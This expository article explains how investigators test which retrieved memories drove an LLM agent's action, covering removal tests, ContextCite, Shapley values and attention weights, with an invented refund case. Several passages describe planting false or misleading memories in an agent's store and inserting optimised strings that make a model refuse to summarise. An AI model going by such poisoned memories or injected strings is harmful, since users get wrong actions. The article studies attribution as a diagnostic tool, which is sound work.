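# Attention weights and other internal signals as evidence of which memories drove an AI agent's action

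## How retrieved memories reach an agent's decision, and what counts as using one

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. The program gives the model a task, carries out whatever action the model writes (a database query, a web search, a message to a customer), feeds the result back, and repeats until the task is over. The model retains nothing between calls, so any information about last week's work has to be in its prompt, the text it receives on the current call. Developers therefore give agents a long-term memory, which is a store of records from earlier tasks kept outside the model. Software copies a few of these records into the prompt before the model acts.

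When such an agent does something odd, its operator will want to know which record was behind it. The operator can remove a record and see whether the agent behaves differently. The operator can also examine signals inside the model as it computes, such as attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of a text draws on each earlier part. Researchers disagree about how much these signals prove, partly because a record can be "behind" an action in several senses.

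### The agent loop

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write one step of the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent has its standing instructions $I$ and a new observation $o_t$, such as a customer's message or the output of a tool. A retriever searches the store $M$ and returns a few records, the retrieved memories $m_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with its trained parameters $\theta$. Given $I$, $o_t$ and $m_t$, it assigns a probability to every possible action, and the software draws the action $a_t$ at random from that distribution, written $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, o_t, m_t)$. Two runs with identical memories can therefore end in different actions, which makes it harder to trace an action to a memory.

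A record that stays in $M$ can't affect the action at that step unless an earlier step already wrote its content into the prompt, so much depends on the retriever. A retriever usually converts the current input and every stored record into lists of numbers and returns the records whose numbers are closest to the input's. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) points out that such an index can find similar records but can't identify causes. For example, a user who asks why something crashed needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. Some systems let the model request memories through a tool. WikiTrace, the system built in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), puts every stored lesson into the prompt and lets the agent open the underlying records with file commands when a lesson seems doubtful.

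Du adds a second equation for what happens after the action, in which software updates the store with the input, the action and the feedback. The agent can then retrieve this record when making later decisions, and one bad record can mislead it for many steps.

Memory stores also differ in what they hold. A raw experience is the step-by-step record of an earlier task, a sequence of observations and actions $\langle(o_1,a_1),\dots,(o_T,a_T)\rangle$ with little or no editing. A condensed experience is a short lesson or summary, which a language model usually writes from one or more such records. Du gives the example of a support agent that has handled hundreds of returns and condenses them into the rule that customers whose goods arrived damaged within seven days qualify for an express replacement. The rule is quick to read and easy to apply, but it leaves out the evidence behind it. That matters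 because, as Lee and colleagues explain, the record of a task typically carries one label, success or failure, which does not identify which of the many actions led to that result, so whoever distils a lesson from the record has to guess.

### From prompt to action

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the prompt becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention weights govern the copying, which is the only way a memory near the top of the prompt can affect an action written at the bottom.

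After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. An action such as a refund command is a short sequence of tokens produced this way.

A log-probability is the logarithm of one of those probabilities. Certainty gives 0, a probability of one half gives about −0.69, and one in a hundred gives about −4.6. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole action is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

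$$\log P(a \mid I,o,m) = \sum_k \log P(a_k \mid I,o,m,a_{<k})$$

Here $a_k$ is the action's $k$-th token and $a_{<k}$ are the tokens before it. Log-probabilities show influence that can't be seen in a transcript. If a memory raises the probability of an action from 0.60 to 0.95, the agent will often take that action with or without the memory, but the action's log-probability still rises by 0.46.

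### An invented example: the refund

The following case is made up, and simple on purpose. A customer writes to a shop's support agent to ask where a late parcel is. The agent issues a refund. Its prompt held three retrieved memories:

- Memory A: in an earlier case, a refund earned a five-star rating.
- Memory B: a refund closed a similar complaint.
- Memory C: parcel status comes from the tracking tool.

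Only C is relevant to what the customer asked, and the agent did not follow it. The operator can see in the retrieval log that A, B and C were all retrieved, but cannot tell from it which memory the agent ignored and which ones it may have imitated.

### Four claims about one memory

Suppose the operator concludes that the agent "used" memory A. That could be any of four claims.

The weakest claim about a memory A is that it was retrieved, meaning that its text was in the prompt. A retrieval log proves only this, and only if no later step truncated the prompt.

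A stronger claim is that the model read A, meaning that information from A's tokens reached the computation inside the model that produced the refund command. Reading a memory does not guarantee that it influences the action, since the model may read C but give more weight to A and B, or read A and do what it would have done without it.

Stronger again is that A changed the action. This is a comparison with a run that did not happen, one in which everything is the same except that A is missing:

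$$P(a \mid I,o,m) \neq P(a \mid I,o,m \setminus \{A\})$$

Removing or altering a memory directly tests whether it influenced the agent's action. But deleting a memory also shortens the prompt and shifts the text after it, so the action may change for reasons other than the memory's content.

Last, A may have improved the action. Judging this requires a standard for what makes an action good, and standards can conflict. For example, the refund may earn a five-star rating even though the customer still doesn't know where the parcel is.

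Most of the records in an agent's retrieval log can be irrelevant to the answer it gave. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about long conversations, with five retrieved entries for each question. They tried nine combinations of storage format and retrieval method, and asked a language model to judge whether each entry contained information that could help. Depending on the combination, the judge found between 10.6% and 29.4% of the entries relevant.

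Yuan and colleagues also had the model answer each question with no memories, and had a judge compare the two answers. Memory improved the answer in 46.2% to 79.0% of cases, depending on the combination. In 6.6% to 29.2% the answer stayed the same, and they labelled those cases "ignored". But an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the memories, because it may have read them and found that they agreed with what it would have written anyway. The test also compares five memories with none, so it can't isolate the effect of any single memory. The two prompts differ in more than the memories, since the one without them also states that there is no conversation history and includes a sentence the model can use to decline to answer.

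When at least one relevant entry reached the prompt, the model seldom answered incorrectly. Such errors made up only 3.9% to 8.1% of all questions, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model reliably uses relevant context. That conclusion is fair for questions whose answer is in the retrieved text, but it is less informative about the refund agent, which must choose among several actions that its memories favour or discourage.

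Lee and colleagues studied agents that act over many steps, in simulated households, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, a retail help desk and everyday phone apps. They wanted to separate the tasks that memory rescues from the tasks that it spoils, which average accuracy lumps together. For each task $i$ they ran the agent three times without memory and took the majority outcome $B_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure). Writing $M_{i,t}$ for the outcome with memory in trial $t$, they defined

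$$\mathrm{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t}=1 \mid B_i=0), \qquad \mathrm{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t}=0 \mid B_i=1)$$

They then ran the agent three more times without memory and scored these runs as if memory had been added, a control that many memory studies skip. In these reruns, 9.7% of outcomes on tasks that the agent normally solved turned into failures by chance alone. The regression rate was 4.5% for their own system and 6.5% for a version that gave the agent the same lessons without access to the records behind them. If an agent fails once after receiving a memory, that is therefore weak evidence that the memory caused the failure.

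A judge model examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. It compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first turn where they diverged, and looked for a cause. It traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a memory that the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the memory itself was wrong. For example, one rule was that a household task ends once an object is beside a lit lamp, but the run that the rule came from contradicts it. The judge found no link to any memory in the other 171 failures, even though the prompt contained memories every time.

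### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it reflects what caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The two properties are independent. For example, "The agent refunded the customer because memory A had taught it that refunds earn five stars" is highly plausible regardless of what happened inside the model.

The 52% that Lee and colleagues report comes from a judge that reads transcripts, so it primarily counts failures for which a plausible cause exists. They note that causes are often implicit and that agents vary from run to run even without memory. An agent's account of its own behavior needs the same caution. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, suggests prompting the model to name the file and quote the instruction responsible when a stored instruction file makes it stop or change course. This is useful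 for finding candidates, but the model generates that answer as it does any other text, and the cited instruction may not be what stopped it.

Faithfulness also depends on which claim an explanation is meant to support. A map of attention weights could accurately show which parts of its input the model attended to and still mislead anyone who takes it to show what changed the action.

### What each kind of evidence requires

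Which of these claims an investigator can test depends on how much of the model the provider exposes.

| Access | What the investigator obtains | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The prompt, the retrieval log and the agent's output | Reruns with a memory removed or changed, scored by counting actions; the agent's own account of its reasons |
| Log-probabilities | Also the probability of tokens the model wrote, and in some systems of any text supplied to it | Small shifts in how likely one particular action is |
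| Open weights | The parameters, and so every internal value | Attention weights, gradients, the behaviour of single attention heads, attribution graphs, and experiments that switch parts of the model off |

Most interfaces that offer log-probabilities return them only for the tokens the model has just written, with perhaps a few alternatives at each position. To measure how memory A affected the likelihood of the refund, an investigator needs the probability of that exact action with and without the memory in the prompt, whether or not the model would have written it. Software for running open-weight models can provide this. According to *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, a thread on the forum of the open-source server vLLM, users can request the log-probability of every token in the input and so score a given completion without generating anything.

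Commercial interfaces have moved the other way. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. About a year later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the newer models had stopped returning them, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. A reply said that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. A user in another thread there, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes a matching error message from the interface.

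OpenAI instructs developers to remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless they have set reasoning effort to "none", which stops the model from writing text for itself before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so log-probabilities are unavailable for both. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so an investigator can try to get log-probabilities from them, but the agent under study will no longer reason before it acts. User reports on older models suggest further problems. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, participants got log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 but often hit server errors when they asked for more than one alternative per token. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* found the log-probability field empty whenever the output had to follow a fixed data format, which is how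 many agents express their actions.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings for Claude models as ignored and the returned field as always empty. It covers only a compatibility layer intended mainly for testing and does not describe how Anthropic's native interface handles log probabilities.

None of the three companies' public interfaces provide attention weights or gradients, so outside researchers study them on open-weight models. OpenAI also tells developers to omit the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, whenever reasoning is on. So an operator who runs the refund agent on GPT-6 Astra can delete memory A and rerun the agent, but has to do this many times and count the refunds. To examine attention weights, the operator would need a different model, which may process the same three memories differently.

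## Testing influence by removing or changing memories

Researchers test a memory's influence directly by removing it from the prompt, which they call an ablation. They also use ablations to check attention weights, gradients and other internal signals. If a signal gives a memory a high score, removing that memory should change the action. Any flaw in the ablation test therefore also affects the evaluation of the signals.

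With software that can score a supplied text, the operator can keep the refund command that the agent wrote, along with any reasoning before it, and compare its probability under different sets of memories. Suppose the invented refund case gives these results:

| Memories in the prompt | Probability of the refund |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.74 |
| A and C | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 |
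| A and B | 0.82 |

### Removing one memory at a time

Leave-one-out removes each memory in turn, keeps the others, and scores the missing memory by the drop in the action's log-probability:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) = \log P(a \mid I,o,m) - \log P(a \mid I,o,m \setminus \{i\})$$

Memory A scores log 0.80 − log 0.74 = 0.078, and memory B scores 0.065. Memory C, which recommends the tracking tool, scores −0.025, because the refund becomes slightly more likely without it. For $n$ memories the test takes $n+1$ runs of the model, one with the full prompt and one for each removal.

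These scores are all small, but removing A and B together lowers the probability of the refund from 0.80 to 0.10, a drop of 2.08 in log-probability and almost fifteen times the sum of their separate scores. A and B contain the same lesson, so either one is enough to produce the refund, and removing them one at a time understates their influence.

*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two memories do the same harm, and the harm is no worse when both are present, leave-one-out gives each of them a score of zero, however large the harm. The same holds for any larger group of duplicates. This problem was already known from work on training data. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes two copyright owners with nearly identical data, who would both get a score near zero and no royalties.

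Yang and colleagues tested how often leave-one-out, which deletes one memory at a time, finds false memories. They planted these among the five memories that an agent retrieved to answer questions about long conversations. With one false memory in the prompt (375 cases), leave-one-out found 68.3%. With two that made the same false claim in different words (285 cases), it found 12.3%, and deleting the memories it flagged restored a correct answer only 6.3% of the time. In one case, the agent was asked which month John had been in Italy. The correct answer was December 2023, but two planted paraphrases gave January. The agent scored 1.00 with neither paraphrase and 0.50 with one or both, so deleting only one did not change the score.

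These duplicates were planted, but an agent's memory probably accumulates many in normal use. A support agent that issues many refunds stores many similar records, and a retriever that ranks by similarity tends to return several of them at once.

### Testing a memory alone

The sufficiency test goes the other way. It starts from a prompt without memories, adds one, and measures how far the action's log-probability rises:

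$$\mathrm{Suff}(i) = \log P(a \mid I,o,\{i\}) - \log P(a \mid I,o,\varnothing)$$

This also takes $n+1$ runs. The table has no row for an empty prompt, but the operator can treat C as part of the background and measure what A or B adds. Adding A raises the probability of a refund from 0.10 to 0.75, and adding B raises it to 0.74. Each is a gain of about 2.0 in log-probability. Neither memory is necessary for the refund, and either is close to sufficient.

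The sufficiency test has the opposite weakness, because it can miss memories that influence the action only in combination. Suppose one memory records that the customer is a premium member, and another that premium members get refunds for late parcels. Neither would have much influence alone, so the sufficiency test could miss both. Leave-one-out would detect both, since the refund depends on having the pair. A memory may also have more influence alone in the prompt than it had alongside competing memories.

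### Replacing a memory

Deleting a memory changes the prompt's layout as well as its content. To limit the change in layout, an investigator can replace the memory with a neutral one of the same length and format. For memory A, the replacement might be a record of how another customer got a copy of an invoice. Using one replacement per memory takes $n+1$ runs, as deletion does, but it is better to try several because no text is guaranteed to be neutral for every task.

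*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) includes a test of this kind on agents that save notes to files and reread them after their prompt has been cleared. At the first clearing, the experimenters split each run into three copies, which continued with the original notes, blank notes, or notes of similar length from a different task in the same environment. Everything else stayed fixed, including the sampling state, which controls the random choice of tokens. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average over four environments, and notes from the wrong task lowered it by 11.5. Replacing blank notes with notes from another task therefore recovered little of the loss, which suggests that the content of the notes mattered. But notes from another task aren't a neutral substitute, because they can mislead the agent. The test also replaces all the notes at once, so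 it can't show which ones influenced the agent.

An investigator can also change what a memory recommends and see whether the action changes to match. If the investigator edits memory A to say that a voucher earned the five-star rating, and the agent starts issuing vouchers, that is much better evidence than a mere drop in refunds. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) applies this idea to robots. Giving a robot the memory of the opposite task history redirected its later behavior toward the wrong target. To check whether the replacement procedure itself did damage, the experimenters also replaced the memory with a reconstruction of the robot's own history. The robots still succeeded in 48 of 48 runs with one control system and 47 of 48 with another. Without such a check, a changed action may show only that the agent reacts to disturbance. Researchers have used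 similar swaps on self-evolving agents, which revise their own memories as they work.

### Fitting a regression to random removals

Testing every pair of memories for redundancy gets expensive, and pairs aren't the only groups that matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many random subsets of the context and fit a regression to the results. Their method has four steps:

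1. Split the context into sources. They mostly use sentences, but a source can also be a whole document or memory.
2. Draw a random list $v$ of ones and zeros, with $v_i = 1$ if source $i$ stays in the prompt and 0 if it goes. Each source has an even chance of staying.
3. Compute $f(v)$, the probability of the original response given the sources that remain, and repeat with new random lists.
4. Fit a linear model to the log-odds of the response:

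$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score for source $i$. The linear model predicts log-odds, which can take any value, because a linear model of the probability could predict values below 0 or above 1. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to zero. LASSO suits this task because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found. In one example, they used 32 random removals for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 99 runs.

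The ContextCite paper tested its scores on answers and summaries from two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One measure was how much removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences lowered the response's log-probability. The other was how well the scores predicted the effect of new random removals. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included leave-one-out and the total of each sentence's attention weights. The attention totals came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

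ContextCite can also expose unexpected causes. In one experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise Wikipedia articles by inserting strings of characters optimised for that purpose. For the article on Tupper Lake, New York, ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the inserted string. The model refused to summarise that article even without the string.

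For the refund agent, a regression without the LASSO penalty on the four rows that include C gives A a weight of 1.82 and B a weight of 1.77, so it detects the two memories that leave-one-out missed. But the regression adds up separate effects, so it can't represent the overlap between A and B. It predicts a refund probability of 0.59 with A and C in the prompt and 0.89 with all three memories, while the true figures are 0.75 and 0.80. The penalty can make this worse by dropping one of two overlapping memories. Yang and colleagues print three cases with a duplicated false memory, picked to show the strengths of a rival method. ContextCite flagged only one of the pair in two of these cases and neither in the third.

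### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Imagine adding the memories to the prompt one at a time, in random order, and crediting each with the change it makes on arrival. A memory's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq m \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

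Here $v(S)$ is the payoff when the prompt holds only the memories in $S$, and the fraction is the chance that exactly those memories are added before $i$ in a random order. For the refund agent, the payoff is the probability of the refund, and C stays in the prompt throughout, so A and B can be added in two orders. Adding A first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.75, a gain of 0.65, and adding it second raises the probability from 0.74 to 0.80, a gain of 0.06. A's average gain is therefore 0.355. B's average gain is (0.64 + 0.05)/2 = 0.345. Together they make 0.70, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

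Deleting A alone lowers the refund probability by 0.06, much less than A's Shapley value of 0.355, so the Shapley value doesn't measure the effect of deleting A. It also doesn't show whether A and B overlap, since two unrelated memories that each added 0.35 would score about the same. Overlap can be calculated separately as 0.80 − 0.75 − 0.74 + 0.10 = −0.59. The result would be zero if the effects of A and B added up, and a large negative number means that each makes the other mostly redundant.

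The main drawback of Shapley values is the amount of computation they need. An exact calculation requires a run for every subset of the memories, so three memories need 8 runs, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. Yang and colleagues instead average over 16 random orderings of the memories. In the cases with a duplicated false memory, this found 83.2% of the planted memories, against 12.3% for leave-one-out, and deleting the flagged memories restored a correct answer in 68.4% of cases. Sampling saved them little computation, though, because the five memories in the prompt have only 32 subsets.

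Their estimates are also rough. In one case, either of two paraphrases alone cut the agent's score from 1.00 to 0, so by their theorem each should get −0.5, but the estimates were −0.281 and −0.156. One likely reason is that a false memory cannot lower the agent's score in a subset that lacks the evidence for the right answer, because the agent fails there anyway.

*MemTrial* (2026), a study of agents that manage investment portfolios, reduces the number of tests by using a fractional factorial design, a method from industrial experiments. The design tests a balanced selection of the possible combinations, in this case 8 of the 16 for four factors. However, it cannot separate the effect of one factor from the interaction among the other three. If that interaction is negligible, the result equals the Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but gives every subset equal weight.

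The table compares the number of prompts that the model has to process under each method.

| Method | Prompts for $n$ memories | For 3 memories | For 10 memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | 4 | 11 |
| Each memory alone | $n+1$ | 4 | 11 |
| One neutral replacement each | $n+1$ | 4 | 11 |
| ContextCite | Chosen by the investigator; 32 to 256 in the original tests | At most 8 differ | 32 to 256 |
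| Shapley, exact | $2^n$ | 8 | 1,024 |
| Shapley, 16 sampled orderings | At most $16(n-1)+2$ | At most 8 differ | At most 146 |

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Even $n+1$ runs take a lot of computation if the model is large and the context holds hundreds of passages. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) collected several shortcuts in *AttriBoT* and tested them on question answering with Llama and Qwen models of about 70 billion parameters.

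One shortcut is to reuse computation. While a transformer processes a prompt, it computes vectors called keys and values for every token. These depend only on the text up to that point, so when the operator removes memory C, the keys and values for everything before C can come from a cache. Removing memory A from the top of the list saves much less, because the model has to process all the text after it again. Caching halves the work on average in theory, and Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times. Caching doesn't change the scores, apart from rounding errors.

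Another approach is to delete whole paragraphs first, pick out the few whose removal matters most, and then test single sentences within those. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. Redundant memories break this assumption. In the refund case, A and B score 2.08 as a group, but their separate scores add up to only 0.14. Removing the group would reveal their influence, but the second stage would remove them one at a time and miss it.

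A smaller model can also stand in for the large one by scoring the response that the large model wrote. The leave-one-out scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter version, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. For more accuracy, the small model can select candidates for the large one to score. Combined, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster.

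The stand-ins always came from the same family as the large model, so these correlations only weakly support using an open-weight Llama to explain an action by GPT-6 Astra. Liu and colleagues judged each shortcut by how well it reproduced the large model's leave-one-out scores. Even a shortcut that reproduced them perfectly would give redundant memories a score near zero.

### Unusual prompts and random actions

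All these methods give the model prompts that its developers may never have intended it to see. A prompt might introduce three relevant memories but list only two, or a lesson might refer to "the case above" after that case has been removed. The model may react to the inconsistency itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took some care to avoid this. For example, on questions with several source documents, they removed a document's title only when they had removed all of its sentences. But ContextCite removes about half of the sources in a typical run, so its weights describe how the model behaves with about half the sources missing. Leave-one-out stays closer to the agent's original prompt, and replacement stays closer still if the neutral text is a good match.

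Sampling noise is a bigger problem for operators who can't get log-probabilities and have to count refunds instead. Suppose they run the agent 100 times with memory A and 100 times without it, and the true refund probabilities are 0.80 and 0.74. The difference of 0.06 is about the same size as its standard error, so the experiment could easily miss it or even get its direction wrong. They would need roughly 770 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The drop from 0.80 to 0.10 when both A and B are removed would show up within a dozen or so runs.

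Removal by counting works well for memories, or groups of memories, that have large effects. Longer tasks add more noise because a small early difference can change the agent's later actions. Splitting a run just before the decision being tested, as in the experiment on saved notes, avoids much of this noise.

### Helping is different from influencing

Many agent studies score removals by task success, because developers care about it and benchmarks already record it. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026), for instance, computes Shapley values for an agent's stored rules based on whether the agent solved each problem, and uses them to decide which rules to retrieve later. Task success is a sensible measure for that purpose, but it is too coarse to show whether a memory influenced an action. Suppose the shop counts a conversation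 as successful if the customer learns where the parcel is. If removing A and B makes the agent send a voucher instead of the refund, both actions count as failures. The score is then the same with or without A and B, even though those memories determined what the agent did.

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, presents a method called Causal Memory Intervention that shows the difference clearly. For each candidate memory, GPT-4.1 answers a question under three conditions: with no memory, with the candidate alone, and with a perturbed version of the candidate. A scorer compares each answer with the correct one, and the method computes

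$$\mathrm{Utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{no}}, \qquad \mathrm{Stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{pert}}$$

The method selects a memory if its utility is positive and its stability is not negative. All candidates can share one no-memory answer, so $n$ candidates need $2n+1$ answers. This sufficiency test is scored by correctness, so it requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

Srivastava describes the stability rule as a check that a memory's benefit survives perturbation, but the rule rejects a memory only when the perturbed version does better than the original. If perturbing a memory destroys its benefit entirely, stability is large and positive, and the memory passes.

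The test set has 87 examples about long conversations, with 89 useful memories, 348 irrelevant ones and 54 harmful ones that Srivastava added to mislead the model. Causal Memory Intervention answered 81.6% of the questions successfully, against 78.2% for ordinary retrieval by similarity, a difference of three questions. It never selected a harmful memory, while similarity retrieval selected 53 of the 54. This is not evidence that intervention can identify harmful memories, because the implementation reads the benchmark's own labels and suppresses memories marked as harmful. Srivastava acknowledges this and says that a deployed system would have to predict the labels.

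The utility scores separate useful memories, which averaged +0.307, from the rest, but they barely distinguish harmful memories (−0.033) from irrelevant ones (−0.009). The harmful memories may still have had considerable influence. Without any memory, the model succeeded on only about 3 of the 87 questions, so there were few correct answers for a false memory to change. A memory that turned "I don't know" into a confident wrong date could have changed the answer completely and still scored close to zero. Comparing the log-probability of the wrong date with and without the memory would have revealed that influence.

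### What ordinary logs can show

Researchers can look for influence in records an agent already produces, which avoids the time and expense of removal tests. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents: one wrote code to query medical records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one classified attacks on networked devices. For each task, they measured how similar the input was to the inputs in the retrieved memories, and how similar the agent's output was to the stored outputs. The two similarities rose together in all three agents. They call this the experience-following property, and say that agents follow a memory more strictly when its task closely resembles the current one.

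That may well be true, but the correlation can't establish it, because similar tasks tend to have similar solutions. If two customers ask where their late parcels are, a competent agent will look up the tracking status both times, and its second answer will resemble the first even if it never sees the first. To rule out this explanation, an investigator would have to keep the retrieved task the same, change the stored solution, and check whether the agent's output becomes more like the new solution.

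In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved tasks for the driving agent but replaced the stored routes, which the agent had planned itself, with the routes that the real drivers took. Success improved immediately. Because this agent retrieves only one memory per task, the swap changes a single memory, and the improvement is good evidence that the content of stored solutions matters. The experiment again measured success, not how closely the agent copied either route. However, when the agent stored only its accurate routes, after about 2,000 tasks it began to do better with those than with the drivers' routes.

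Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that a common kind of log can't determine the value of any memory, however long the log is. The log lists which memories the agent retrieved for each task and whether it succeeded, and a memory's value is its average contribution to success. The problem is that most retrievers return the same number of memories every time. If that number is two, raising every memory's value by 0.1 and lowering the agent's assumed success rate without memories by 0.2 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the log can't distinguish the two sets of values. In the simplest case, the log can show that memory A is worth more than memory B, but not whether either is worth anything. If the retriever always returns A and B together, the log can't show which is worth more. Behnam checked 55 configurations of fourteen standard memory benchmarks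 and found none in which the log determined any memory's value.

The remedy is to vary what the agent retrieves, so that its ordinary work includes small removal experiments. Behnam's system retrieves a different number of memories from task to task and gives some places to relevant memories it has rarely retrieved. On one set of questions, this raised the share of memories whose value could be determined from 0.1% to 79.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

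## What an attention weight measures

Removal tests take many runs of the model. Reading attention weights takes much less computation, because an open-weight model computes all of them every time it processes a prompt. An operator who has saved the refund agent's prompt and its refund command can run both through the model once and read the weights on memories A, B and C. The meaning of those weights depends on how the model computes and uses them.

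### How a head computes its weights

Take one attention head at position $i$, where the model is about to choose the first token of the action. Write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$ when it enters the layer. The head uses three matrices of learned parameters to compute a query at position $i$, and a key and a value at every position up to and including $i$:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

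The query and the keys determine where the head reads, and the values determine what it copies. The head scores each position with a scaled dot product, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query. The score is high when the query and the key are long and point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate when the vectors have many entries. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

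$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{u \le i} e^{s_{iu}}}$$

Every weight is positive, and they sum to 1. The head's output is a weighted sum of the values, which a fourth matrix $W_O$ converts back to the size of $x_i$:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$$

The layer adds this output, and those of its other heads, to the vector at position $i$.

To simplify the refund agent example, we can treat each memory as a single token and ignore the rest of the prompt except its first token. If the scores are 2.64 for the first token, 1.10 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C, their exponentials are about 14, 3, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives weights of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

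A weight is therefore a share, so it depends on every other score in the prompt. If the operator deleted A and the other scores stayed the same, B's weight would rise from 0.10 to 0.12, even though B had not changed.

### The size and direction of what the head copies

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is only one of two factors in the head's output. The other is the vector $f(x_j)$, which can be long or short. Suppose the lengths in the refund example are these:

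| Position | Attention weight | Length of the copied vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt token | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Memory A | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Memory B | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Memory C | 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 |

The first token receives most of the attention and contributes least. C contributes as much as A with a third of the weight.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed ranking tokens by $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, the length of a token's transformed vector multiplied by its attention weight, instead of by the weight alone. They tested this on BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. On average over BERT's heads, the standard deviation of the unweighted lengths, $\lVert f(x_j) \rVert$, was 22% of their mean. In the head where they varied most, they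 ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The correction mattered most for punctuation and for the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage. These tokens had large weights but short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so for separators the two factors largely cancelled out. Vector length also seems to reduce the influence of common words in BERT, since rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75) but about the same attention weights. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the product of weight and length matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights alone.

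Length still leaves out direction. Suppose the choice between the refund and the tracking tool depends on how far the vector at position $i$ moves along one direction, with positive values favouring the refund. If A's contribution has length 0.30 and a cosine of 0.5 with that direction, it moves the vector 0.15 towards the refund. C's contribution may be at a right angle to that direction and have no effect on the choice, or it may point the opposite way, as might be expected if C recommends the tracking tool. C would rank the same by length in either case. Two long contributions can also cancel completely if they have equal length and opposite directions.

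Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, prove a version of this for a small classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. It has a single attention layer, and its output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h=1}^{K} W^{(h)} \sum_t \alpha^{(h)}_t v^{(h)}_t$$

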